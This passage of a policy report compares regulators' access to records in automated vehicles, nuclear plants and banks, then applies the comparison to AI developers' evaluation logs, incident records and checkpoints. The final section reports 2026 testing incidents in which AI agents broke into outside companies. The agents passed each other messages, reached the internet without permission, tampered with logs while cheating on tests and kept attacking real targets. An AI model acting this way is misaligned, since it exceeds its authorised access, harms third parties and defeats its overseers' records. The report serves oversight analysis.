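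The UN regulation requires "continuous performance monitoring and reporting" (UN News). The manufacturer does this monitoring, so the phrase does not mean that regulators receive a live feed. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the negotiations (*Automated Driving Systems*, 2026), the regulation relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service reports than on strict pass-or-fail tests. That makes it more important that regulators can check the reports. Draft UN guidance would help by requiring that anyone entitled to the data can retrieve it through a publicly available standard, whether the company stores it in the car or elsewhere (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*).

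### Search warrants in the United Kingdom

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the Secretary of State send a regulated company an information notice. The notice can demand documents, set the deadline and require the company to supply information in a form that does not yet exist. It can also require the company to send a particular person to provide the information, so the Secretary of State could hear from engineers who had seen something important in the logs instead of from the company's lawyers.

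The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also provides for warrants to search a company's premises and seize items. With a warrant, officials could look for records that the company had missed or left out, whereas in NHTSA's investigations of Tesla, the company searched its own files. Under the Act, officials can also require reports from police and local authorities, which would give them a second source on a crash.

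UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Bill [HL] Explanatory Notes* list ignoring a notice, giving false safety information and withholding safety information as offences, with an aggravated offence if someone dies or is seriously injured. The Act also provides for fines and allows senior managers to be held liable.

Much of this may not yet apply. The power to send information notices was not in force when the Act became law in 2024, and it is unclear whether ministers have since activated it. The Act's separate part on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. That part includes rules on collecting and sharing information, but its civil sanctions did not start on that date.

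### Continuous transmission in China

China comes closest to giving regulators a live feed of driving data. Under trial guidelines that its transport ministry issued in December 2023, automated vehicles in commercial service should send key operating data to the operator and the local transport authority in real time. If a vehicle crashes or its automated driving fails, it should also store data from at least the preceding 90 seconds. Since the 2010s, China has required makers of electric cars to send data, including location, to government-backed platforms, whether or not the cars drive themselves.

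China has also been writing national rules for automated driving. Its representative told the UN forum in January 2026 that these build on the UN draft and include additional and more detailed provisions.

Unlike a data request, a live feed from the car gives the authority its own copy of the data even if the company later overlooks its copy, as Tesla did in the Florida case. The authority can also easily see when a car stops transmitting. However, the company still designs the software that selects what to send, and a broken antenna can interrupt the feed to the authority as well as the one to the manufacturer.

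The rules in the four jurisdictions compare as follows:

| | California | United Kingdom | European Union | China (2023 guidelines) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the car must record | Sensor data | Left to more detailed rules | 17 kinds of event, without video | Operating data, including video |
| How much, and for how long | 30 seconds before a collision, kept for three years | Left to more detailed rules | No fixed period; memory for about six months recommended | At least 90 seconds before a crash or failure |
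| Who can demand it | The DMV | The Secretary of State | Depends on other EU and national law | The local transport authority receives it |
| How fast | A reasonable time, or less if there may be an imminent hazard | By the date in the notice | No deadline in the recording rules | In real time |
| Continuous or on request | On request, plus regular reports | On request, or by search under a warrant | Stored in the car, plus manufacturers' reports | Continuous |
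| Penalty for withholding it | Restriction, suspension or loss of the permit | Criminal prosecution or a fine, once in force | Left to general vehicle law | None in the guidelines themselves |

### Privacy, secrecy and the volume of data

A robotaxi's records can reveal where passengers live, whom they visit and what they say in the car. Its outside cameras also film bystanders, who never agreed to ride in it. Records that are more useful for explaining a crash also tend to reveal more about the people nearby.

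In the EU, when someone reads the automated driving log alongside the conventional crash recorder, the extracted data must not include the date, the time or anything that identifies the vehicle or its owner. Investigators see how many seconds before the crash each event occurred. Removing these details is a good safeguard for research, but a regulator checking a particular company's report would need other evidence to match the data to the crash. The UN's draft guidance would likewise restrict access to timestamps to comply with data protection law.

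In California, a company must tell passengers what personal information the system collects beyond what it needs to drive safely, or anonymise that information. The rule gives little protection to people filmed by the driving cameras, because the car needs those images to drive safely. For privately owned cars, the DMV lets manufacturers leave the time, place and vehicle number out of their quarterly reports on breakdowns. The UK Act has sections on protecting information and on how officials may use what they obtain.

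Surveillance is a stronger objection to China's approach. A live feed of every car's location could help the authorities follow a dissident as easily as investigate a crash. Chinese officials have defended the electric-car feed as a way to improve public safety, plan infrastructure and prevent subsidy fraud. Those purposes may be genuine, but most do not require the live location of an identifiable car. Access on request exposes far fewer journeys, though the regulator has to know which ones to ask about.

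The volume of data is another reason for regulators to request data rather than receive a live feed. A robotaxi with nine cameras, each producing 5 megabits of video a second, would generate about 20 gigabytes an hour. A fleet of 1,000 such cars driving ten hours a day would produce roughly 200 terabytes daily, and no regulator has the staff to watch that. A one-minute clip from all nine cameras is about 340 megabytes, which an official can download and watch several times. A regulator could get most of the benefit of a live feed by having cars automatically send it a clip like this after each crash.

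Companies also worry that raw data will reveal how their software works. This concern is weak for the EU's event log, since competitors would learn little from knowing when a car changed lanes. It is more reasonable for California's object-tracking footage, which shows what the software recognised and when. Protecting that information from competitors is a reason to limit publication, but a poor reason to keep the footage from the DMV.

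### Has access changed a safety decision?

The Cruise case is the clearest example, though it predates California's new rules. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits eleven days after obtaining the full video, but the tip from another agency also mattered. California's new right to see companies' full NHTSA reports would not have helped, because Cruise's report left out the dragging.

With a live feed, the DMV could have had the video that night. But someone at the agency would still have had to keep watching after the car first stopped, and the news reports at the time gave officials little reason to do so.

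It is too early to judge most of the newer powers. California legislators held a hearing on the DMV's data collection and enforcement tools on 8 June 2026 (California State Assembly, 2026), only six weeks after the DMV adopted its rules. Police could not yet issue notices to automated vehicles.

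## What do resident inspectors add, and what do they miss?

Vehicle regulators mostly work at a distance, so they have to know which records to ask for. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, keeps its own staff at every operating nuclear power plant. These resident inspectors can read a plant's logs, walk over to the pump described in an entry and question the person who wrote the entry.

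The NRC's predecessor began posting inspectors at plants in a pilot that ran from 1974 to 1976, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. The NRC adopted the idea in 1977 and assigned 20 inspectors in 1978. When part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the NRC diverted staff to deal with the accident, which at first slowed the program. That September, 40 inspectors were on site, against a goal of 49, according to an early NRC status report. The agency then planned for 157 by the end of the 1980 fiscal year, and by 1981 it had resident inspectors at every operating plant. It now has about 150, including a few at fuel factories and construction sites.

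NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), the manual in force since July, assigns two resident inspectors to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three. A site should not go more than three working days in a row without a qualified inspector. Nights, weekends and holidays get much less attention. They total about 5,600 hours a year, and the manual sets a minimum of 50 hours of inspection during them, so inspections may cover less than 1 percent of that time. Inspectors are told to keep these visits unpredictable.

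Resident inspectors' access rests on section 50.70 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, reproduced by FindLaw (2025). The operator must open its records, premises and activities to inspection and provide a free office where nobody can watch or overhear the inspector. It must also give residents "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once they have met the usual security and radiation rules. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. According to an NRC paper on the rule, the comparison with employees came from people who commented on the draft. It makes obstruction easy to recognise, because an inspector should be able to enter the pump room whenever a mechanic can.

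### From a night log to a formal finding

On an ordinary day, resident inspectors visit the control room, read the operators' logbook, watch tests and repairs, and ask employees whether anything worries them, according to the NRC's description of the job. They also read the plant's corrective-action documents, in which employees report problems and managers record their responses.

Suppose Tuesday night's log records that a bearing on a backup cooling pump ran hot during a test. On Wednesday morning the inspector looks at the pump and sees that the oil is low. The corrective-action files show that a mechanic reported the same bearing 30 days earlier and that a supervisor closed the report without ordering a repair. The mechanic confirms this, and the maintenance procedure shows that the plant should have replaced the bearing. The NRC manual favors this approach, which puts observation first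 and uses documents and conversations to confirm what the inspector saw.

The inspector then decides whether the plant's failure was more than minor. If it was minor, the plant has to fix the pump, but the NRC normally leaves the problem out of its report and does not track it. If it was more than minor, the NRC estimates how much the failure added to the risk of damage to the reactor core and grades the finding green, white, yellow or red. If the pump could not have worked during those 30 days, and losing it raises the chance of core damage by 3 in 100,000 per year, the added risk is about 2.5 in a million. The NRC's usual boundary between green and white is one in a million, so this finding would be white and would normally bring extra inspections. If the inspector had caught the problem after ten days, the added risk would have been about 0.8 in a million and the finding would have been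 green.

Residents check only a small part of what a plant does. Under the manual, they should pick "smart" samples, meaning the equipment and activities that matter most for safety, instead of random ones. That is a sensible use of two people's time, but finding no faults in those samples doesn't show how common faults are in what the inspectors didn't check.

### Fewer inspection hours since 2025

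The NRC has begun to cut this work back. In July 2025 it told inspectors to aim for the minimum number of samples in each procedure, instead of an average number as before. In February 2026 its executive director proposed much larger cuts, which the commissioners approved on 25 March. Together with planned changes to security inspections, these cuts reduce routine inspection by 38 percent, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. A typical two-reactor site had been getting 2,012 hours of inspection a year, so it would now get roughly 1,250.

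*Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) keeps at least two resident inspectors at each existing plant and cuts a net 232 hours a year from their routine inspections. The residents will spend much of the freed time helping with engineering, security and emergency-planning inspections that specialists from the NRC's regional offices used to carry out.

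The specialists face a larger cut. Their engineering inspections had averaged 280 hours a year at each site. King wanted a smaller team to spend 175 hours there every year, but the commissioners chose to hold that inspection only once every three years, according to *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026). That averages 58 hours a year, a cut of almost 80 percent. The commissioners also kept a team inspection of how well plants find and fix their own problems, but only every three years. The team will have two members instead of four and cover one area instead of four, according to *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes* (Obadina and Siwy).

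King's main argument is that plants have become safer. Events that could have led towards core damage have fallen by about 60 percent since 2000, and emergency shutdowns happen about half as often as in the early 2000s. This is decent evidence, because a shutdown happens whether or not an inspector is watching. Counts of inspectors' findings are weaker evidence. The number of low-risk findings that NRC staff identified themselves was lowest in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections, and then rose again, though the plants had probably not become much safer for that one year. The NRC has also raised the threshold for a finding that is more than minor, so it expects to document fewer of them, and that drop won't necessarily mean that plants are performing better.

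### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole in the reactor head, the steel lid of the reactor. The hole was about 4 by 5 inches across and 6 inches deep, Nuclear Engineering International reported. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held back the reactor's high-pressure cooling water. This water, which contains boric acid to help control the nuclear reaction, had leaked through a cracked nozzle in the head, and the acid had eaten away the ordinary steel around the nozzle for years. An NRC history of the event ranks it among the most serious in the country's nuclear history.

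Resident inspectors were assigned to Davis-Besse the whole time its reactor vessel head was corroding. They could not watch the head because it sits inside the containment building, where radiation limits access while the reactor is running. Inspecting it closely meant waiting for a refueling shutdown, about every two years. Between shutdowns, the corrosion left traces elsewhere. *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, an NRC brochure, lists boric acid and fine rust particles clogging the filters of a radiation monitor, and acid deposits on the fins of the air coolers. By mid-1999 staff were changing the monitor's filters far more often than before. An NRC inspection team sent in after the corrosion was discovered concluded that evidence of it had existed since at least 1998.

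The plant's own files also contained warnings. Working notes in NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002) mention a 1996 problem report that became one of the ten oldest at the plant before anyone resolved it. They also record that several people had helped clean the head without raising concerns, and that a former vice president had not considered the boric acid on it important. Leaky joints above the head had been dripping acid for years, so staff had a familiar explanation for it and could easily miss a new leak.

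The most uncomfortable evidence is a photograph from the refueling shutdown of April 2000, which shows rust and boric acid streaming from the reactor head. GAO (2004), the auditing arm of the US Congress, reproduces the photograph and states in the caption that someone showed it to a resident inspector at the time. Boric acid is white, so a red deposit suggests that steel is dissolving. The inspector had this evidence two years before the discovery, but it did not lead the NRC to act.

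The NRC's task force gave three reasons for the failure. The agency, the plant and the industry had not properly followed up earlier cases of acid corrosion, the plant had not given safety problems enough attention, and the NRC had not put together information it already had. The filters, the air coolers and the photograph each had a plausible innocent explanation, but someone who considered all three together, and knew how fast boric acid can corrode steel, would have had good reason to demand a closer inspection. Blaming the agency seems fairer than blaming one inspector. According to the NRC's inspector general, Bell (2004), in *Agency Response to the Office of the Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*, NRC management acknowledged in January 2004 that the agency's work during the 2000 shutdown showed "an institutional failure".

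The company's account was also false. In autumn 2001, after another plant had found dangerous cracks, the NRC considered making Davis-Besse shut down early for an inspection. The company argued that it could safely wait, and the NRC let the plant run until February. In a 2006 settlement with federal prosecutors, the company accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC about earlier inspections of the reactor head, and it agreed to pay $28 million. The plant had video of those inspections, and the resident inspectors had a legal right to see its records, but that right did not ensure that anyone would compare the video with the company's letters to NRC headquarters.

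The NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* page lists 51 recommendations, all but two of which senior managers endorsed. Several concerned how inspectors use the information they have. The NRC was to train staff to keep a questioning attitude, follow up signs of leaking coolant and assess problems that a plant had left unresolved for years. Some of the recent cuts affect the same areas. King recommended fewer hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion, citing good industry performance and a survey. The smaller team inspection is the one best placed to notice a report that has been open since 1996. Many plants have replaced their reactor heads with more resistant designs since 2002, so less attention to this fault may be justified, but it is harder to justify spending less time on whether plants resolve old problems.

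### Examiners inside large banks

American bank regulators station examiners at the largest banks for similar reasons, but a bank examiner has little to look at except records. In 2012 JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. JPMorgan's main federal supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), had about 65 examiners at the bank. They learned how serious the problem was after newspapers wrote in April about one of the office's traders, whom rivals had nicknamed the "London Whale".

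*JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, a 2013 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reconstructed what the examiners had received. In early 2012, as the losses grew, the bank left information about the portfolio's performance out of routine reports, and the OCC did not pursue the missing material. The bank had also stopped sending the OCC daily profit-and-loss figures for its investment bank for a time. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had reportedly ordered this because he thought the regulator was getting too much information. Those figures covered a different division, so they would not have exposed the Whale's trades, but the episode shows that the examiners relied on data that the bank could stop sending.

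The OCC did receive other warnings. The Chief Investment Office exceeded its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012, and the bank's reports to the OCC disclosed breaches. The bank also told the OCC about a new risk model, which cut the investment office's estimated risk roughly in half overnight. The OCC had reason to question a fall that large, because there was no matching fall in the trades. In late January the investment office told examiners that it planned to shrink the portfolio. The portfolio instead grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March. As at Davis-Besse, the regulator lacked some information and left some warnings unread, and more access would have solved only the first problem.

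Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, claimed that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York fired her as an examiner for refusing to change a finding about Goldman Sachs. The New York Fed had hired her in October 2011 to examine Goldman and dismissed her seven months later. She said her superiors had pressed her to change her finding that Goldman lacked a proper company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this and said it had dismissed her over her performance. A judge threw out her lawsuit in 2014 without deciding who was right, because the law protecting bank whistleblowers did not cover the supervisory guidance she had relied on. An appeals court agreed.

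Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio program *This American Life* published parts of them in 2014. In one meeting, a senior Fed official called a Goldman deal "legal but shady". After a meeting with the bank about the deal, a colleague worried that pressing too hard might discourage Goldman from telling the Fed about such deals in future. The recordings do not settle why Segarra lost her job, but they do show a practical reason for examiners to defer to a bank, which is that they depend on its goodwill for information. The New York Fed had commissioned a review from the finance professor David Beim in 2009, which found that its staff deferred too much to banks and were reluctant to speak up.

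### Is it worth having someone there?

An inspector on site can start work within minutes of an accident, without waiting for the company's report. Resident inspectors also hear things that nobody puts in writing. A mechanic may mention that a pump has "always been like that", and employees can bring a safety complaint to someone they already know. The ban on announcing an inspector's arrival gives staff less time to tidy up. After Three Mile Island, an NRC plan had inspectors look for unauthorised wiring and for temporary connections still in place despite being listed as removed, neither of which a regulator in Washington could have found by reading the records.

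Inspection also costs less than complaints about it might suggest. The NRC bills plants for inspectors' time. At an assumed $300 an hour, 2,012 hours come to about $600,000 a year for a typical site, and the 38 percent cut saves about $230,000. A large reactor that sells its power at $40 per megawatt-hour earns about $960,000 a day, and Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years after the discovery. Plant staff also spend time answering inspectors, which could easily double the cost, but preventing one shutdown would still pay for many years of inspection. Staffing is a more serious limit than cost. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird 2026) reports that seven resident offices were less than 90 percent staffed in 2025, which was an improvement.

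Critics of stationing inspectors on site worry most about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to share the outlook of the company it is supposed to check. This can happen without bribery. An inspector who sees the same competent engineers every day will start to trust them, and may accept "it's only the leaky joints again" more readily from a friend than from a stranger. NRC residents usually live near the plant. The agency discourages them from attending social events with plant employees and makes them disclose existing relationships. Its definition of objectivity rules out hostility as well as favoritism, and an NRC manual chapter requires managers to check for both by watching inspectors at work.

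An inspector's presence may also lead everyone else to relax. In March 2007 a former security manager alleged that guards were sleeping on duty at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The NRC's regional office decided that this was not an immediate safety concern. Resident inspectors worked at the plant throughout, but according to POGO, a group that campaigns against government misconduct, they began investigating only in September, after a television station said it had a leaked video of the guards. POGO blamed the NRC's practice of letting companies investigate such allegations themselves.

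The NRC and its inspector general sometimes disagree about whether inspectors missed something. At Diablo Canyon in California, corrosion hidden under insulation caused a leak in a backup cooling system in 2020. The inspector general investigated allegations that the NRC had inspected that system inadequately two months before the leak was discovered, and criticised the agency's work. NRC staff replied that the procedures in use were appropriate. Both could be right if the procedures did not call for inspectors to look under the insulation.

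### Rotation, second reviewers and visiting teams

The NRC's main defense against capture is to move its resident inspectors. In 1997 they could stay at one plant for five years, and the following year the agency extended the limit to seven. Safford (2025), in *Staff Requirements*, records the commissioners' decision to allow ten. The agency made these changes because it was struggling to fill the posts, not because of evidence that inspectors stay objective for longer than people had thought. Hanson (2025), then a commissioner, explained in voting for the ten-year limit that having to move house every seven years puts people off. NRC (1997) had already described rising departures and falling experience among residents, but it also credited the five-year limit with helping to keep them objective.

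The commissioners asked for a later review of how the ten-year limit affects recruitment and retention, but not of how it affects objectivity. The NRC has a measure called "Resident Inspector Objectivity through Diverse Experience", which it rated red for 2025. Aird attributes the rating to that autumn's government shutdown and expects it to recover. The measure's name suggests that it tracks the variety of inspectors' experience, not whether long-serving residents report fewer problems. The agency could test that with its own data by comparing findings from the last two years of one inspector's tour with those from the first two years of the successor's. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) has investigated inconsistent guidance on tours and objectivity.

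Some evidence from outside the nuclear industry is consistent with the worry that inspectors report fewer problems at sites they know. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied almost 17,000 audits of factories that supply global brands and found that auditors reported fewer violations when a member of the team had audited the factory before. Factories may have fixed some problems between visits, which could explain part of the difference, and the result does not apply directly to the NRC because the auditors worked for private firms.

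Regulators also lose knowledge when they rotate inspectors. The Federal Reserve's inspector general reported in 2014 that the New York Fed had identified risks in JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office several years before the losses and had planned examinations that it never carried out. The New York Fed lost much of what its staff knew about the office when it reorganised its team in 2011. At a nuclear plant, an inspector in the eighth year might remember that the filters once needed changing only monthly, while a newcomer would have to find this in the records. The NRC allows the old and new inspectors to overlap for up to twelve months, which reduces this loss.

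The evidence for a second reviewer is stronger. State and federal agencies take turns examining many state-chartered American banks on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared how the two treated the same banks and found that federal examiners downgraded them almost twice as often. Because the schedule was fixed, the difference can't be explained by federal examiners visiting worse banks. The study suggests that who employs an examiner can matter as much as what the examiner sees. That limits what rotation within one agency can do, because a new inspector from the same regional office may notice different things but still has the same boss.

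Visiting teams bring expertise that two residents cannot have. A corrosion specialist shown the Davis-Besse photograph would probably have understood it. King concluded that the engineering teams had met their safety objectives but placed a heavy burden on the NRC and the plants. A team that comes every three years, however, arrives on dates the operator knows in advance and depends on the residents to tell it where to look. Cutting the teams while giving residents more specialist work therefore weakens a check that might have caught the residents' mistake in 2000. The commissioners ordered extra training for residents and a broad assessment of the combined changes. They also said they could restore inspections if safety declines significantly, but waiting for a decline would work poorly for corrosion that takes four years to show.

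Inspectors also need someone at the agency who will listen. Lochbaum (2015) reports in *Supporting the Nuclear Front Line* that only about half of the residents felt adequately supported in an earlier survey by the NRC's inspector general. The manual now requires regional managers to give residents regular opportunities to raise concerns.

### Which conditions need a power plant?

Resident inspection has worked reasonably well at nuclear plants under conditions that large banks only partly share:

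| Condition | Nuclear plant | Large bank |
|---|---|---|
| Access without asking first | The same as an employee's | Broad legal powers, but much of the data comes in reports the bank prepares |
| Something to check the records against | Pumps, valves, gauges and rust | Mostly other records |
| Location of the risk | One fenced site | Many offices, with the Whale's trades in London |
| Speed of change | Equipment lasts for decades | A portfolio tripled in three months |
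| A standard for what counts as a fault | Written requirements and numerical risk thresholds | Often guidance and judgement |
| Consequences | Extra inspections, fines or a shutdown | Lower ratings, fines or restrictions |

A legislature could create the legal right of access, the written standard and the consequences for any industry. The other three depend heavily on a fixed physical plant. An inspector there can catch a false log entry by looking at the pump, and two people can cover a site only if the dangerous equipment stays there. An embedded evaluator at an AI company would be closer to a bank examiner, because the company can change a model or move it to another data center within hours, and most of the evidence is on the company's own computers.

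Even nuclear plants may not always have resident inspectors. Developers are planning smaller reactors with new designs, and King leaves open whether those sites will need resident inspectors at all.

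## What would access to an AI developer's logs, incident records and checkpoints involve?

An AI developer keeps much of its safety evidence in three kinds of file. An evaluation log is the full record of a test of a model. An incident record is the company's internal file on an event in which its system caused or nearly caused harm. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, at one point in training. A regulator can only read logs and incident records, but it can run a checkpoint and observe the model's behavior directly.

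### Evaluation logs

A developer's summary of a test is often a score and a sentence or two, which may not show how many attempts there were, which version of the model was tested or whether the grading was right. The log contains the exact instructions, everything the model wrote, each tool it used and what the tool returned, the settings and the grading. It may also include the model's chain of thought, the working text it produces before it answers or acts. A complete log also covers repeated runs and runs that failed or crashed. A regulator can use it to check a claim about how often a model behaves safely and under what conditions.

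Suppose a model passes a safety test 30 percent of the time, and the developer runs the test ten times and reports the best run. The chance that all ten runs fail is 0.7^10, or about 3 percent. The chance of at least one pass is therefore 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97 percent, and the developer can almost always write, truthfully, that the model passed. A regulator with the log might find this:

| Log field | In the invented case | What the regulator can work out |
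|---|---|---|
| Run number and start time | Ten runs in one afternoon | The developer repeated the test |
| Checkpoint, prompt and settings | Identical every time | Nobody fixed the model or the test between runs |
| Status | Eight runs "completed", two "crashed" | The developer may have dropped failures from the count |
| Transcript | One "crashed" run ends with the model doing what it should have refused to do | That run was a failure |
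| Score | Three passes | The model passed three of nine valid runs |

The developer may not have meant to mislead anyone. An engineer who thinks the test software is faulty might rerun the test until the software seems to work, and keep the last result. A regulator that had the model but no log could also catch the problem by repeating the test, because a model with a 30 percent pass rate has about a 6 in a million chance of passing ten times in a row.

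A developer looks better on tests of dangerous abilities if it reports too few runs. If a model can break into a protected system in one attempt out of ten, a single run will probably fail and suggest that it can't. Even with ten runs, there is a 35 percent chance that all of them fail. An attacker can keep trying, so for these tests a regulator should want the best result from ten runs. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators need lasting access to the same model, partly so that developers can't cherry-pick their best runs.

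Averages can also hide behavior that appears in only some runs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a hacking exercise 43 times with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In nine of the runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Someone who read five randomly chosen transcripts would have had a 29 percent chance of missing all nine.

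### Incident records and the 2026 testing breaches

An incident record should show when the first warning came, who received it, what they decided and what they later concluded about the cause. A regulator can use it to check a company's claim that it found a problem quickly, contained it or understood it. A summary written afterwards can easily leave out warnings that staff dismissed.

In 2026 several developers disclosed that their models had broken into outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. In such a test, the developer asks a model to hack a simulated target and switches off some safeguards to measure what the model can do.

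The first company to notice one of these attacks was a victim, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how it detected the attack itself and reconstructed it from more than 17,000 recorded events, without knowing whose model was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer concerned about its own data.

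On 19 July one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged agents acting against OpenAI's own infrastructure. While investigating that activity, which was not part of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found login credentials for Hugging Face. Hugging Face told OpenAI that it had already replaced two of them, and that an outside account OpenAI had identified also appeared in its own investigation. The companies could connect the two events because each had kept its own records. By then a week had passed since the attack ended, and Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, The Decoder reported.

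OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public account, on 21 July, that its security team had discovered the activity internally, and it credited Hugging Face with stopping it on Hugging Face's side. A later technical report from OpenAI added that there had been several earlier warnings. In late May an internal team had seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led responders to the cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had compromised an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline, made changes and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

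OpenAI's first account was not false, but it left out that staff had seen warning signs for weeks. OpenAI now accepts that some of those signs could have triggered an earlier response. It deserves credit for publishing them, but a regulator would want the 27 June alert itself, along with the name of whoever decided the test could continue and the reasons they gave.

The dates an investigation covers also matter. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. But Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that OpenAI had defined the incident as running from 7 to 13 July.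 The May, June and 5 July warnings came before that. Greenblatt also reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs while cheating on the test, so a regulator cannot assume that such logs are genuine.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the transcripts of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes break-ins at three organisations over six runs. Anthropic managed to reach two of the organisations, neither of which had detected the activity, and the third is not known to have noticed either. Only Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, could have discovered the break-ins from the test logs.

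Random sampling would not have helped much, because a regulator who picked 1,000 of those runs would have had about a 4 percent chance of including any of the six. Somebody has to search the whole set, and at this scale an AI usually does it. Anthropic's first search missed a group of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic discovered this serious omission in August because it was assembling records to share with METR, an outside organization. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which a first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. A person would need about 77 working years to read those at one minute each.

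Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning the model's tendency to behave as its developers intend. The test instructions had wrongly said there was no internet access, and Claude had repeatedly written that its targets were simulated. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also attributed the incidents to motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. In a September assessment, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

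Anthropic had misread accurate logs. It learned more by restarting the models partway through the transcripts and changing the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 continued much as before when Anthropic made it clearer that the target was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real, and Anthropic had cited this in July as grounds for cautious optimism, but the model kept attacking in most of the reruns. An outside reader with only the transcript could not have discovered this.

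Meta disclosed its incident on 5 August. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Anthropic had described a similar fault involving Irregular as a misunderstanding between the two companies. Unnamed sources cited in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* said Meta's model had also changed the victim's internal systems. A letter from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) raised questions about Meta's containment, its detection of unusual activity and its process for authorising tests with weaker safeguards. A regulator could settle those questions with Meta's records of alerts, approvals and test configuration, but hardly with its public statement.

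Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, also during a test that Irregular ran (Willison 2026). An outside testing firm may hold a second set of logs, so a regulator that had asked Irregular for its records might have found incidents at three developers with one request. The regulator could also have compared Irregular's account of each misconfiguration with the developer's. Asking Irregular would not have helped with the Hugging Face attack, which came from a test that OpenAI ran internally.

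AISI ran the Mythos 5 tests itself, so it had the transcripts from the start and published its findings without waiting for Anthropic's account. The two still disagree about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but both can read the records they are arguing about.

A regulator would also have to decide how many incident records it wants. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and began a new process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Ten days later, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Many are probably trivial, but reviewing 20,000 at an hour each would take ten people a year. NHTSA faced a similar difficulty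 when it decided not to require reports of near misses. An AI regulator could require reports only above some threshold of harm and read a sample of the records below it to check that companies were not misclassifying serious incidents.

### Checkpoints and versions without safeguards

A product name can cover many checkpoints. Anthropic's fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. A regulator with access only to released models could not have tested either. With the right checkpoint, a regulator can repeat a developer's test, ask questions the developer did not ask, and check whether the tested version matches the one on sale.

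Earlier checkpoints can help investigators trace a fault to its source. If a model starts deceiving its users shortly after a new set of training exercises, those exercises are the most likely cause. Anthropic looked for the source of Claude's biased reasoning in this way. It found examples during training, but they did not become more common as training went on, and it could not identify a single root cause. METR has called for independent root-cause investigations of such behavior. These would be difficult if developers routinely deleted intermediate checkpoints. Storing every checkpoint would be expensive, so a regulator might ask developers to keep a few from each stage of training.

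A regulator also needs versions without safeguards, to see what a model could do if somebody found a way around its refusals. Suppose two released models each refuse 99 of 100 requests for help with a weapon. With their safeguards removed, one gives a usable answer to 60 of the requests and the other to only two. Only the first becomes dangerous if its refusals are bypassed, but tests of the released models would not show this difference. The regulator still needs the protected versions to judge how well the safeguards work.

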